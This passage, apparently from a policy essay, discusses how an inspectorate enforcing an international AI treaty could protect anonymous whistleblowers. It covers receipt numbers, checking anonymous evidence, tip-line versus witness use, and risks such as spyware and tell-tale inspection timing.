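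The inspectorate also cannot protect or pay someone it cannot identify. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute promises whistleblowers asylum, which requires a name at some point. Anonymous sources could come forward when they needed help, but they would have to prove that they had made the report, and the receipt number could serve as proof. GlobaLeaks stores receipt numbers only in a scrambled form, which lets the system check a number without keeping the number itself. An inspectorate could keep this scrambled form and the date of the report after deleting everything else. An engineer who lost her job could then show that she had reported a violation before her employer dismissed her. Until then, she would have to keep the number somewhere safe, which carries some risk.

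Anonymous evidence is also harder to test. Without a name, inspectors cannot check that the engineer worked where she claims or had access to the document she sent. Three reports of the same violation might come from three colleagues or from one person. A rival company could send a forged memo to provoke an inspection. An accused state would probably demand to know where the evidence came from, as Iran did when the IAEA accused it of collecting confidential documents. An inspectorate that had deleted the original file could not answer, even in private.

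How serious these problems are depends on what the inspectorate wants to do with the report. A criminal court may convict someone partly on a witness's testimony, so the judges need to know who the witness is and the defence needs a fair chance to challenge the testimony. The court can hide the name from the public, but it has to keep a record of it. An inspectorate that uses the report only as a tip needs just enough information to decide where to look. If inspectors then find undeclared chips or records of the training run, they can base their case on what they found without mentioning the tip.

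An inspectorate should work like a tip line whenever it can, and most of its whistleblowers could then remain anonymous. It will occasionally need a witness, for example when a company has destroyed its records and an engineer has the only copy. Staff should then explain the risks, ask for her consent, and open a separate file with stronger protection and a later deletion date. WADA's signed agreements with whistleblowers serve a similar purpose. The engineer should be free to refuse, even if the inspectors then have to drop the case.

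### What minimisation cannot hide

If the engineer's employer or government has put spyware on her phone, they can read her report before the inspectorate does. Israeli agencies reportedly did this to Palestinian groups that were preparing evidence for the International Criminal Court. GlobaLeaks also cannot protect a whistleblower who has a surveillance device at home or tells friends about the report. The inspectorate can advise her on safer devices, but it cannot control whether she follows the advice.

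A document can identify the whistleblower even after staff have removed its metadata. Her employer may have a log of everyone who opened the file, or may have changed a few words in each copy so that it can be traced to its recipient. The inspectorate should therefore not show the document to her employer or quote from it, even though this may mean giving up some persuasive evidence.

The inspection can also help the company identify the engineer. If inspectors arrive a week after a confidential meeting and go straight to the right server room, the company will look for the source among the people who attended. The inspectors could wait for a routine visit, hide the important question in a long list, or look for satellite images or purchase records that would justify the same inspection. Each of these takes time, and the company could delete the evidence in the meantime. In an urgent case,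 the inspectors may have to inspect without this cover. They should warn the engineer first, so that she can leave the country or find a lawyer. If she reported anonymously, she will get the warning only if she logs in to read it.
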